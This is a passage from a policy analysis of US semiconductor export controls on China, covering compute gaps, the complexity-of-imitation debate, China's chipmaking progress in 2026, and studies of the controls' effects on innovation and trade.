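Clever engineering can narrow a gap in compute, but the gap returns if the leader adopts the same method. This bears on the view, common after DeepSeek released V3, that such engineering had made the chip controls pointless. Suppose the leader has 800 units of compute and the follower has 100, and the follower's engineers find a method that gets four times as much from each chip. While they keep it private, the follower's 100 units do the work of 400, and the gap falls from 8:1 to 2:1. When the leader adopts the method, its 800 units do the work of 3,200, and the gap is 8:1 again. On the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time, the follower's lag would fall from almost ten months to a little over three, then return to almost ten.

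A general gain in efficiency helps the follower catch up only while it stays private. DeepSeek published its methods with its model, so American laboratories could adopt them at once. Those laboratories publish much less about their own methods, so some may already have been using similar ones. To catch up this way, the follower would have to keep finding private improvements faster than the leader, and finding them takes compute for trial runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

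Some gains stay with the follower because they come from removing a handicap that only the follower has. By overlapping calculation with data transfer, DeepSeek recovered all the time it would have lost to the H800's slow links. An American laboratory using the same method on H100s would save less, since it had less delay to begin with. But such a method can only bring the follower's chips up to their full speed, and cannot make up for having fewer of them.

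A stronger objection to the controls, which also applies to an indexed threshold, is that some capabilities need only a fixed amount of compute. Suppose that a model able to find serious flaws in software takes 400 units to train. The leader has 800 units and can train it, but the follower has only 100 and cannot. Then someone publishes a method that is four times as efficient. The leader still has eight times as much compute, but the model now takes only 100 units, so the follower can train it too. A government that hoped to deny the follower this dangerous capability altogether has failed, even if its overall lead is intact. Distillation has a similar effect, because it lowers the compute a follower needs to match an existing model.

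Heim replies that controls limit a whole industry more than they limit a single training run. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them widely. In the example, the follower uses all 100 of its units to train the model and has none left to run it for customers or train the next one, while the leader can do all three at once. Moonshot's K3 is free to download, but it is too large for an ordinary computer, and most of the chips that can run it come from American companies.

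Heim's argument is reassuring about some dangers but not others. It does not apply to an intelligence agency that wants one copy of a model to search for flaws in a particular system, because that takes little compute after training. Running millions of copies as workers in an economy, or thousands as researchers in a laboratory, takes a lot of compute, so the chip controls can limit these uses even when the model is of the same quality.

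## Whether growing technological complexity protects the leader

A ban does more harm if the target cannot learn to make the banned item. Some scholars think that advanced technology has become so complex that copying it takes decades, even for a rich country with stolen blueprints. But complexity also gives engineers more ways to design around a rule, so it can work against the leader.

### Complexity, novelty and cost

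A technology is complex when it has many parts, those parts strongly affect one another, and much of the know-how for making it is unwritten. The number of parts matters because many faults arise between parts rather than inside them. A product with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, so complexity also depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. The bricks in a wall hardly affect one another, but in a chip factory a small error in one layer can ruin the layers above it.

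Complex technologies are often new and expensive, but complexity is distinct from novelty and cost. DeepSeek's method of balancing the load between experts was new, yet other laboratories could copy it from the company's report. Jet engines are more than eighty years old, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Many countries can build a motorway, even though one costs billions. A rival with a large budget can overcome high cost, and it can learn new methods by reading, but it can acquire the unwritten know-how behind complex technology only through practice or by hiring people who have it.

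### Gilli and Gilli on copying weapons

International relations scholars have long assumed that followers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy what the leader paid to discover. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue from four premises that this advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons.

1. Weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

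2. An imitator therefore needs a much stronger industrial base before it can copy anything. Gilli and Gilli call this absorptive capacity, and it includes laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce went from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within a year. In the Cold War, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use the information.

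3. Much of the know-how is tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The United States itself lost the ability to make a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million.

4. The know-how belongs to organisations rather than individuals. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so an engineer who defects can take along only a small part of what a rival needs.

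Gilli and Gilli conclude that imitation now saves little time or money, and they test this on two cases. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three earlier ones. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy minister resisted larger ships because of their cost. Germany still matched the British design within three to five years. German 6-inch armour was about as good as 8-inch British plate, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

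China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Yet its J-20 entered service only in 2017, and it had weaker engines than the American F-22 and features that made it easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015, and one engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

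The German case is convincing, but the Chinese one is open to other readings. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving at 14 to 20 per cent of the cost of each aircraft, but the prices they cite ($100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 per cent. China also took about as long to develop the J-20 as the United States took to develop the F-22, although it started from copies of Soviet aircraft of the 1950s and 1960s. Without foreign designs it would probably have needed longer. Some of the evidence about the J-20's faults comes from anonymous sources, and all of it dates from 2018 or earlier.

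### Objections and replies

Gilli and Gilli dispute Michael Horowitz's warning that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to their article in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). In the article, Gilli and Gilli argue that commercial factories cannot do the work that advanced weapons require. A stealth aircraft can lose its protection from radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, and no carmaker needs that precision. This argument does not apply to chips, because the most demanding chip factories are commercial. But the article's premises about tacit and organisational knowledge don't depend on who the customer is.

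A critic could also object that a country may not need to match the F-22 to keep American aircraft away from its coast, so a worse copy does not necessarily mean a failed programme. Franz-Stefan Gady raised a version of this objection in an interview with Mauro Gilli, pointing out that an anti-ship missile costs about a million dollars and an aircraft carrier $13 billion. Gilli replied that China is also building carriers and stealth fighters, so it evidently does not think missiles are enough.

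The political scientist Robert Farley objected that the two cases differ in novelty, since Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. Gilli and Gilli reply, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, that Dreadnought's turbines and fire control were also recent, and that the F-22 improved on an existing stealth aircraft, the F-117, reducing the radar signature from that of a golf ball to that of a metal marble. They add that their theory concerns change over 150 years, not differences between innovations of the same period. Their reply makes novelty a less likely explanation, but two cases can't fully separate it from complexity.

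Farley's other objection, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), matters more here. He notes that Gilli and Gilli say little about export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. China may have trailed partly because no government would sell it the best engines. In that case complexity alone does not protect the leader, because a country can buy what it cannot make unless export controls prevent it. Chipmaking is a good example. Samsung recently ordered about 20 of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines and does not need to know how to build one. Chinese factories would presumably have bought them too if the Dutch government had allowed it.

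The most common response Gilli and Gilli got from political scientists was that a country with enough political will finds a way. Mauro Gilli replies in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), that some skills take years of practice however much a government wants them. He does not claim that imitation is impossible, and the article says explicitly that China is not destined to fail. His argument therefore implies a delay, and its value to a regulator depends on how long the delay lasts.

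### How many steps widen a small gap in skill

Suppose a factory makes a chip in 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The yield, or share of good chips, is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A factory whose steps succeed 99.95 per cent of the time has a yield of about 61 per cent, though the difference would be hard to notice in any single step.

| Number of steps | Yield at 99.95% per step | Yield at 99.9% per step | Better factory's advantage |
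|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 61% | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 61% | 37% | 1.6 times |
| 2,000 | 37% | 14% | 2.7 times |

Both factories do worse as the number of steps grows, but the weaker one declines faster. Growing complexity therefore widens the gap in output even if the gap in skill stays the same. The follower can close the output gap without new science by halving its error rate, which it does by processing many wafers and tracing the faults. Real factories do better than those in the table because they inspect wafers along the way, repeat some failed steps, and sell chips with the faulty sections switched off.

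Rising complexity also makes the leader's next generation harder to develop. If it delays the leader's new products as much as it delays the follower's copies, the lead in time does not grow. Chipmaking shows signs of this. TSMC's latest processes have barely shrunk the memory cells inside a processor, so a Chinese foundry that is generations behind in other respects is less far behind in the size of those cells.

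### Replacing EUV with repeated DUV steps

A factory prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they print through a film of water, can produce lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres in one exposure. The finest wires in SMIC's best process, called N+3, repeat every 32.5 nanometres.

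A factory can get finer lines out of DUV in two ways. The first is to divide the pattern among several masks and print them one after another, so that the lines from one exposure fall between the lines from another. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports up to four exposures for a single layer in China. Each exposure has to line up with the others almost perfectly. The second is to print coarse lines once, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for every line printed. Repeating the procedure gives four. This avoids some alignment errors but adds several rounds of coating and etching, and the factory still needs more exposures to cut the lines where the circuit requires gaps.

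Ahmad and Wagner (2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*) cut open a Huawei phone processor and found measurements that fit the second method. The wires at the finest level are 21.5 to 24 nanometres wide, with gaps of about 10 nanometres between them. An alignment error of 2.4 nanometres, the limit in the American rule on lithography machines, would take up about a quarter of such a gap.

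The extra steps needed without EUV lower yield and output and raise the cost of each chip. Suppose a process takes 1,000 steps with EUV and 1,200 without it, and that each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Without EUV, the yield falls from 37 to 30 per cent, and each wafer takes a fifth longer to process. The same factory then makes about a third fewer good chips, and each costs roughly 47 per cent more if costs rise in proportion to the number of steps. The figure of 200 extra steps is invented, and the calculation leaves out the price of an EUV machine, which is $200 million to $300 million.

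### Where Chinese chipmaking stands in late 2026

SMIC's N+3 process packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5 per cent more than TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV. Ahmad and Wagner put it 38 per cent below the densest version of Intel's newest process, 18A. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also places it well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's processor lags further. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt rather than 4.5, though part of that difference comes from Apple's design rather than from manufacturing.

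Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, still without EUV. Each change this requires is plausible by itself, but they expect the step to be harder than the last one because more layers would need quadruple patterning and every error would matter more.

China's chipmakers are limited more by how many advanced chips they can produce than by transistor density. In February MForum, a Russian site summarising a Nikkei Asia report, put China's capacity at 20,000 wafers a month for 7- and 5-nanometre processes, with plans for 100,000 within one to two years and 500,000 by 2030. It also repeated a rumour that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres is only 30 per cent. If a wafer holds 80 large AI dies, 20,000 wafers would give 480,000 working dies a month at that yield, and 960,000 if SMIC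 doubled the yield without adding machines. Phone processors take some of this capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, conclude that the shortage of capacity holds back Chinese AI chips more immediately than design skill does.

SMIC's finances provide little evidence about the advanced processes. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. But the AI-related orders that exceeded the company's forecast were for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which factories can mostly make on older lines.

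The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, makes the tools and planned about five for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. The machines still need testing and remain far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with 130 from ASML. Chinese toolmakers do much better in other chipmaking steps. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts their share of the home market at 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, though probably mostly for older kinds of chip.

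Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The hardest part is the mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML and which take months to produce and align.

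In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to a Russian report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, switched off, with a stated output of more than 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, an early generation of ASML's production machines had 125 to 150 watts, which was still far from enough for mass production. Langdao Silex seems to have measured its output before the losses on the way to the wafer, so the real gap in power is more than eightfold. The company expects to bring the source to market in three to five years.

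The prototype counts partly against Gilli and Gilli's argument. ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to build such a machine, but the prototype already existed. A group of experienced engineers can evidently carry more know-how than a lone defector. But a prototype is easier to build than a machine for mass production. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and the light-sensitive coatings, masks and protective films all have to work with it. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China is unlikely to have a mass-production machine within the next decade, and points out that Nikon and Canon never built one (The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*).

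In late October, the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, against about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to two people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, while Samsung was already selling HBM4.

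This memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because the maker has to stack 8 or 12 chips and connect them through tiny vertical wires. If each layer of an 8-chip stack succeeds or fails independently, a yield of 25 per cent means that 84 per cent of layers succeed, and a yield of 70 per cent means that about 96 per cent do. With the same success rates per layer, the yields for a 12-chip stack would be 12 and 58 per cent, so SK Hynix's advantage would grow from 2.8 times to 4.7 times. CXMT went ahead anyway because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere and smuggled memory can cost several times the normal price.

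### More parameters to trade

Complexity also weakens a rule that limits only one or two features of a product. Suppose a system's performance is the geometric mean of its features, and a rule cuts one of them in half. With two features, the designer has to double the other to make up the loss. With five, each of the other four must improve by 19 per cent, and with ten, each of the other nine must improve by 8 per cent. Many small improvements are usually easier to find than one large one.

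The sum works only if a strong feature can make up for a weak one. If the worst feature determines overall performance, halving that feature halves performance, however good the others are.

Huawei is trying to make up for its weak factories with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers face to face, so signals travel shorter distances. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei hopes this will help raise the speed of its fastest phone core from 2.75 gigahertz to about 5 by 2031. Its first processor with the technique, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went into a phone announced in October 2026.

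Huawei says that by 2031 its chips will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, with 295 million transistors per square millimetre. It counts the transistors in every layer above a given area of the package, so stacking two layers made on an older process doubles the figure. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner put an AMD chip due in 2026 at 460 million, so stacking does not put Huawei ahead. But because stacking raises density without a newer process, a regulator who assumes that a factory's process sets the density of the finished chip will underestimate what the factory's customers can build.

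BIS can add the missing measure, as it has done several times. Its chip rules now refer to TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth, transistor counts, high-bandwidth memory, total computing power and the location of a customer's headquarters. These seven measures form 21 pairs, and a company could try to trade one measure against the other in each. It needs to find only one profitable trade-off that BIS did not foresee. Longer rules also produce more mistakes, and BIS had to replace its limits for memory chips within six weeks.

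### Manufacturing against system design

Which effect is stronger depends on how modular the technology is, as does the number of workable routes. In manufacturing, doing one step very well generally can't make up for a fault at another, whereas system designers can often strengthen one part to offset a weaker one.

| Technology | Can strength in one part make up for weakness in another? | China in late 2026 |
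|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | hardly, since light, mirrors and masks must all work | a prototype, not known to have made chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | very little, since one bad layer can spoil a stack | first production, 20–30% yield |
| Advanced chip process | partly, since extra steps replace EUV at a cost in yield | in phones, but short of capacity |
| Stacked processor | to a fair extent, since shorter wires offset slower transistors | first phone on sale |
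| System of many linked chips | largely, since more chips offset weaker ones | in commercial use, with high power consumption |

Controls have more effect where the first two rows apply. Chipmaking machines are also easier to control than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that manufacturers produce the machines in small numbers and that they are heavy and hard to install and maintain, whereas smugglers can easily hide chips. Buyers also depend on the maker's engineers for years, so the exporting country controls some of the unwritten know-how.

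The bottom rows depend on the top ones. Huawei can link 384 chips to compensate for the weakness of each, but SMIC has to make the chips and someone has to supply the memory. Reuters reported in September that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

Know-how may also spread faster within a country than between countries. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two best processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. American foundries would be very unlikely to give a competitor their best process, and Gilli and Gilli assume in their fourth premise that organisations keep such knowledge to themselves. A control that names SMIC becomes less effective if a second company learns to do the same work. Hua Hong will still have to raise its own yields, and how long that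 takes will be a better test of the complexity argument than another prototype.

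## Effects of controls on innovation in both countries

Even where copying is slow, a control may not widen the lead. A ban gives Chinese firms a reason to invent what they used to buy, and it takes customers from American firms that pay for research out of sales. Economists usually test such effects with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the firms that a control affects filed 10 patents a year before it and 16 after, while similar unaffected firms went from 10 to 12. Economists would attribute 4 of the 6 extra patents to the control and the other 2 to whatever raised patenting in general. This estimate is reliable only if the comparison group is well chosen.

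### Chinese importers after the 2007 rule

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain goods with civilian uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many American exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the army and stopped selling altogether. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review.

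Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped categories but none of the 59. They followed both groups to 2013 and adjusted for changes in each county, so that local government support would not be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

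Firms that imported controlled goods bought 89.5 per cent less of them by value from the United States. Total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not fill the gap. The same firms raised their R&D spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, and the number of inventors named on those applications rose by 30.4 per cent.

After the ban, the firms' patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and their patents on other subjects by 41.6 per cent. The firms seem to have put new money into research, because their other patents should have fallen if they had only moved engineers to replacing lost imports. But their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent.

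The Chinese companies that supplied these importers responded more narrowly. Their patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent, while their other patents hardly changed. The rise was from a very low base and amounts to 0.07 extra patents per supplier each year, or about 90 a year for all 1,321 suppliers.

The main weakness is that BIS chose which 18 categories to drop based on how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The goods that stayed controlled were therefore probably harder to replace, and may have belonged to industries that Beijing already wanted to develop. When Liu and colleagues paired each importer with a very similar firm from the other group, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The 361 per cent result for suppliers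 could also be inflated, because the records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014. A company that became a supplier because of the rule would count as one that the rule affected.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

Controls on named firms may have had the opposite effect. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) studied companies that BIS put on the Entity List between 2013 and 2019. Using data on about 28,000 Chinese firms that patent regularly, they matched listed companies with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. After listing, a company filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than expected from its matches, or 14.0 per cent fewer when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it.

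They trace most of the loss to broken ties with American inventors. From 2002 to 2012, about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants won at the main international offices had an American co-inventor. Listed companies worked with fewer Americans after the controls, and the fall in patents came almost entirely from companies that had worked with Americans before. Companies without such ties had no significant fall, and by some measures they patented more. The most inventive tenth of companies in each industry also lost less, as did companies in sectors where China was already close to the American frontier.

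The effects reached companies that BIS had not listed. Chinese firms in the same technical fields as the listed companies, or in fields that build on their technology, filed slightly fewer patents. Firms in fields that the listed companies draw on filed slightly more. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers, although the two studies disagree about the listed companies.

Most of the listings are recent and the patent data stop in 2021, so the study mainly measures the first few years after listing. Other shocks also hit Chinese firms at the time. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* that American import tariffs also reduced Chinese patent filings. Cao and colleagues compare firms within the same sector and year, which removes a tariff's average effect on a sector but would not remove the extra harm to a listed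 company that exported more to the United States than its matches did.

Other studies of the same list find the opposite. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, looked at companies traded on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List raised patent applications and R&D spending. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also found gains among blacklisted firms. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports more innovation at the blacklisted firms and at their Chinese competitors and suppliers, where state-owned companies led the increase. Companies on a stock exchange can raise money more easily than most, so these samples may lean towards firms that were able to respond. Still, whether the effect is positive or negative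 seems to depend on which firms a study includes, and the 9.9 per cent fall is not settled.

### Why patents can rise in one study and fall in another

A firm that can no longer import an American instrument can still hire, attend conferences and work with American engineers on other projects. A firm on the Entity List loses suppliers of all kinds, and its American partners become wary of sharing anything with it. Many of the companies in Cao's study lost collaborators, which should harm research more than losing an input, as the importers in Liu's study did.

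The studies also cover different periods. After 2007, Chinese firms could still learn from abroad in most fields, and Liu and colleagues followed them for six years. Firms that BIS listed in 2018 or 2019 appear in the data for only two or three years, during a trade war. A firm needs time to build a laboratory, so early results may show the loss of foreign help before any replacement appears.

A firm's distance from the frontier also matters. Many of the 2007 importers were ordinary manufacturers with few or no patents, and it is easier to go from no patents to a few than to stay at the frontier without foreign partners. Within each study, though, experience helped. Patents rose more after 2007 among firms that had patented before, and fell less after listing among the top innovators. This fits Gilli and Gilli's point about absorptive capacity, since a ban mainly stimulates firms that already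 know how to do research.

Part of the disagreement could come from using patents to measure innovation. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a Chinese type of patent for smaller improvements, while Cao and colleagues did not. But Liu and colleagues also found a rise in full invention patents that the patent office later granted, so utility models cannot be the whole explanation. A listed company may also patent less without inventing less, because it has lost foreign markets in which a patent was worth having or because it prefers to keep military work secret.

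Even if both studies are right, the national effect is unknown. In an invented example, 100 listed Chinese companies file 50 patents each a year and 5,000 importers file 0.2 each. A fall of 9.9 per cent among the listed companies would remove 495 patents a year, and a rise of 41.3 per cent among the importers would add 413. The total would fall slightly, but with 7,000 importers it would rise.

The October 2022 controls included both kinds of restriction. They limited the sale of goods to every buyer in China, and they barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers therefore lost inputs and colleagues at the same time, while the state was spending heavily on substitutes, so neither estimate can be applied directly to them.

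### Where Chinese buyers turned after 2020

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured how recent chip controls affected trade. They used monthly data on exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking machines from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies, from January 2017 to August 2024. They combined three comparisons: controlled products with uncontrolled ones, China with other destinations, and the months before each of four American controls with the months after.

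American chip exports to China fell by about 21 per cent. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. A second method, which counts only continuing trade, gives a fall of 36 per cent with much more certainty. Neither figure is a very good measure of trade in the chips the rules mainly target, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and many never passed through an American port. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8 per cent, which may be a better measure of the controls' effect. The customs categories also combine advanced chips with ordinary ones.

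The six economies other than the United States exported 66.2 per cent more of the controlled types of chipmaking equipment to China, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. Exports rose by 139 per cent from the European Union, 94 per cent from Singapore and 65 per cent from Japan, but fell by 37.7 per cent from Taiwan. American exports did not change significantly.

Not all of the 66.2 per cent increase in allied sales to China was a response to US controls. China was already building factories, and its buyers had reason to hurry before the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls. The increase linked to the November 2023 controls was 74.2 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for those of October 2022, and the difference looks partly like stockpiling. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in China's demand for broader classes of product,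 the estimate fell to about 37 per cent, still a large increase in sales by allies whose help the United States needed.

In 2007 Chinese importers could not get substitutes for American goods from other countries, and they did more of their own research. After 2022 Chinese chip factories could often buy a Dutch or Japanese machine instead. This probably weakened the pressure on them to develop Chinese tools, but it also gave them the capacity to make chips that the American controls were meant to keep them from making. A control is worst for the United States when American firms lose the sale and the customer still gets a machine from another country.

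### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, tracked American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had added to its lists. It compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers.

The affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms, as the law required. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next. Over the following three years, they did not find additional customers at home or in allied countries to make up the loss.

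Suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the market within 20 days of a listing, an average loss of $857 million each, or about $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Banks gave them less in term loans, charged them higher interest and required earlier repayment. The suppliers' spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

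These results are weaker evidence about innovation than they first appear. R&D spending was not among the main outcomes, and a fall in share price reflects investors' expected losses, not a cut in research. The main estimates for revenue and jobs also leave out 17 suppliers whose shares did not react most strongly to their customer's first listing. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results with these suppliers included. Their data cover many industries and years, and most of the listings came before the boom in AI chips.

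Studies that measure innovation directly reach different results. Anwar and colleagues found losses among American suppliers, and *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that the suppliers' innovation and finances both worsened. Cao and colleagues, who studied all American firms in the affected technical fields, found no significant change overall, but a decline among firms that had worked with Chinese inventors. These findings are compatible if suppliers innovate less while their American competitors innovate more. Controls can also harm companies well beyond the sales they forbid. Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 2014 American restrictions on Russia also reduced the affected firms' exports of other products and to other countries, and lowered their average payroll.

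The largest chip companies have done much better. Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by CSIS, classifies the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index as affected or unaffected by the controls, based on what their managers told investors. It compares their R&D spending in the two years before and after each measure. After the Huawei listing of 2019, both groups raised R&D spending by about 30 per cent. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised it by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent.

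Schumacher's method cannot show that the controls did no harm. He compared simple averages, and the companies hit by the 2022 rules were the ones selling to AI data centres, whose demand for chips surged in the same two years. Without the controls, these companies might have raised research spending by 80 per cent. He also used the index's membership as of September 2024, which favours companies that had done well. But the study rules out the simplest argument against controls, that losing Chinese sales makes American chip research shrink.

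### The lost-revenue argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has argued for years that controls reduce the money available for American research. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) starts from the industry's high fixed costs. If a chip costs $1 billion to design and the company sells a million, each has to earn $1,000 to cover the design. If the company loses a quarter of those sales, each has to earn $1,333. The company must then raise its prices or spend less on the next design, while a competitor that keeps the Chinese market can spread its costs over more chips.

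ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* puts numbers on the argument. In 2024 China bought $151.3 billion of chips, and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of them, or about $77 billion. The American industry spent 17.7 per cent of its revenue on R&D, so losing the whole Chinese market would remove about $14 billion of the industry's $56.2 billion research budget. ITIF also modelled smaller losses:

| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost, billions of dollars | R&D lost at 17.7%, billions | Share of US chip R&D | Revenue gained by Chinese firms, billions |
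|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 19.2 | 3.4 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 38.4 | 6.8 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 76.7 | 13.6 | 24% | 9.1 |

ITIF says full decoupling is hypothetical. In every scenario, South Korean, European and other foreign firms gain the most, not Chinese ones, because ITIF divides the lost sales by existing market share and assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to block those firms' sales. Washington already uses that rule widely. The model leaves out chipmaking machines, where the current loss looks fairly small. Applied Materials estimates that a little over a fifth of its Chinese market is closed. If the same share holds for Lam Research and KLA, the three companies together lost about $5 billion of sales in their 2025 fiscal years.

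The model also assumes that research spending changes in proportion to revenue. According to Nvidia's annual reports, however, its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion two years later, while its R&D spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion, so R&D fell from 27 to 10 per cent of revenue. A company that earns far more than it can usefully spend on research could probably lose some sales without cutting its research budget. ITIF's assumption is more plausible for a supplier with thin profits.

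Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the New York Fed study, argued in the CSIS debate *Back & Forth 5* that controls are "a self-inflicted wound" if the aim is to keep leverage over China, because they make Chinese firms more independent. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman replied that the relevant measure is how American firms stand relative to their competitors, not how much profit they lose. They also pointed out that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so some of that independence would have come anyway. In their view the greater danger is that foreign suppliers undercut the controls, as Chinese firms could then catch up sooner and return to world markets with substitutes. The European trade figures suggest that this danger was real for machines.

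### Satellites

Critics of controls often point to the American satellite industry, which lost its dominant position after its export rules became stricter. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American engineers helped find out why. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1998 it moved commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list. The rules for weapons exports then applied to them even when the customer was an ally.

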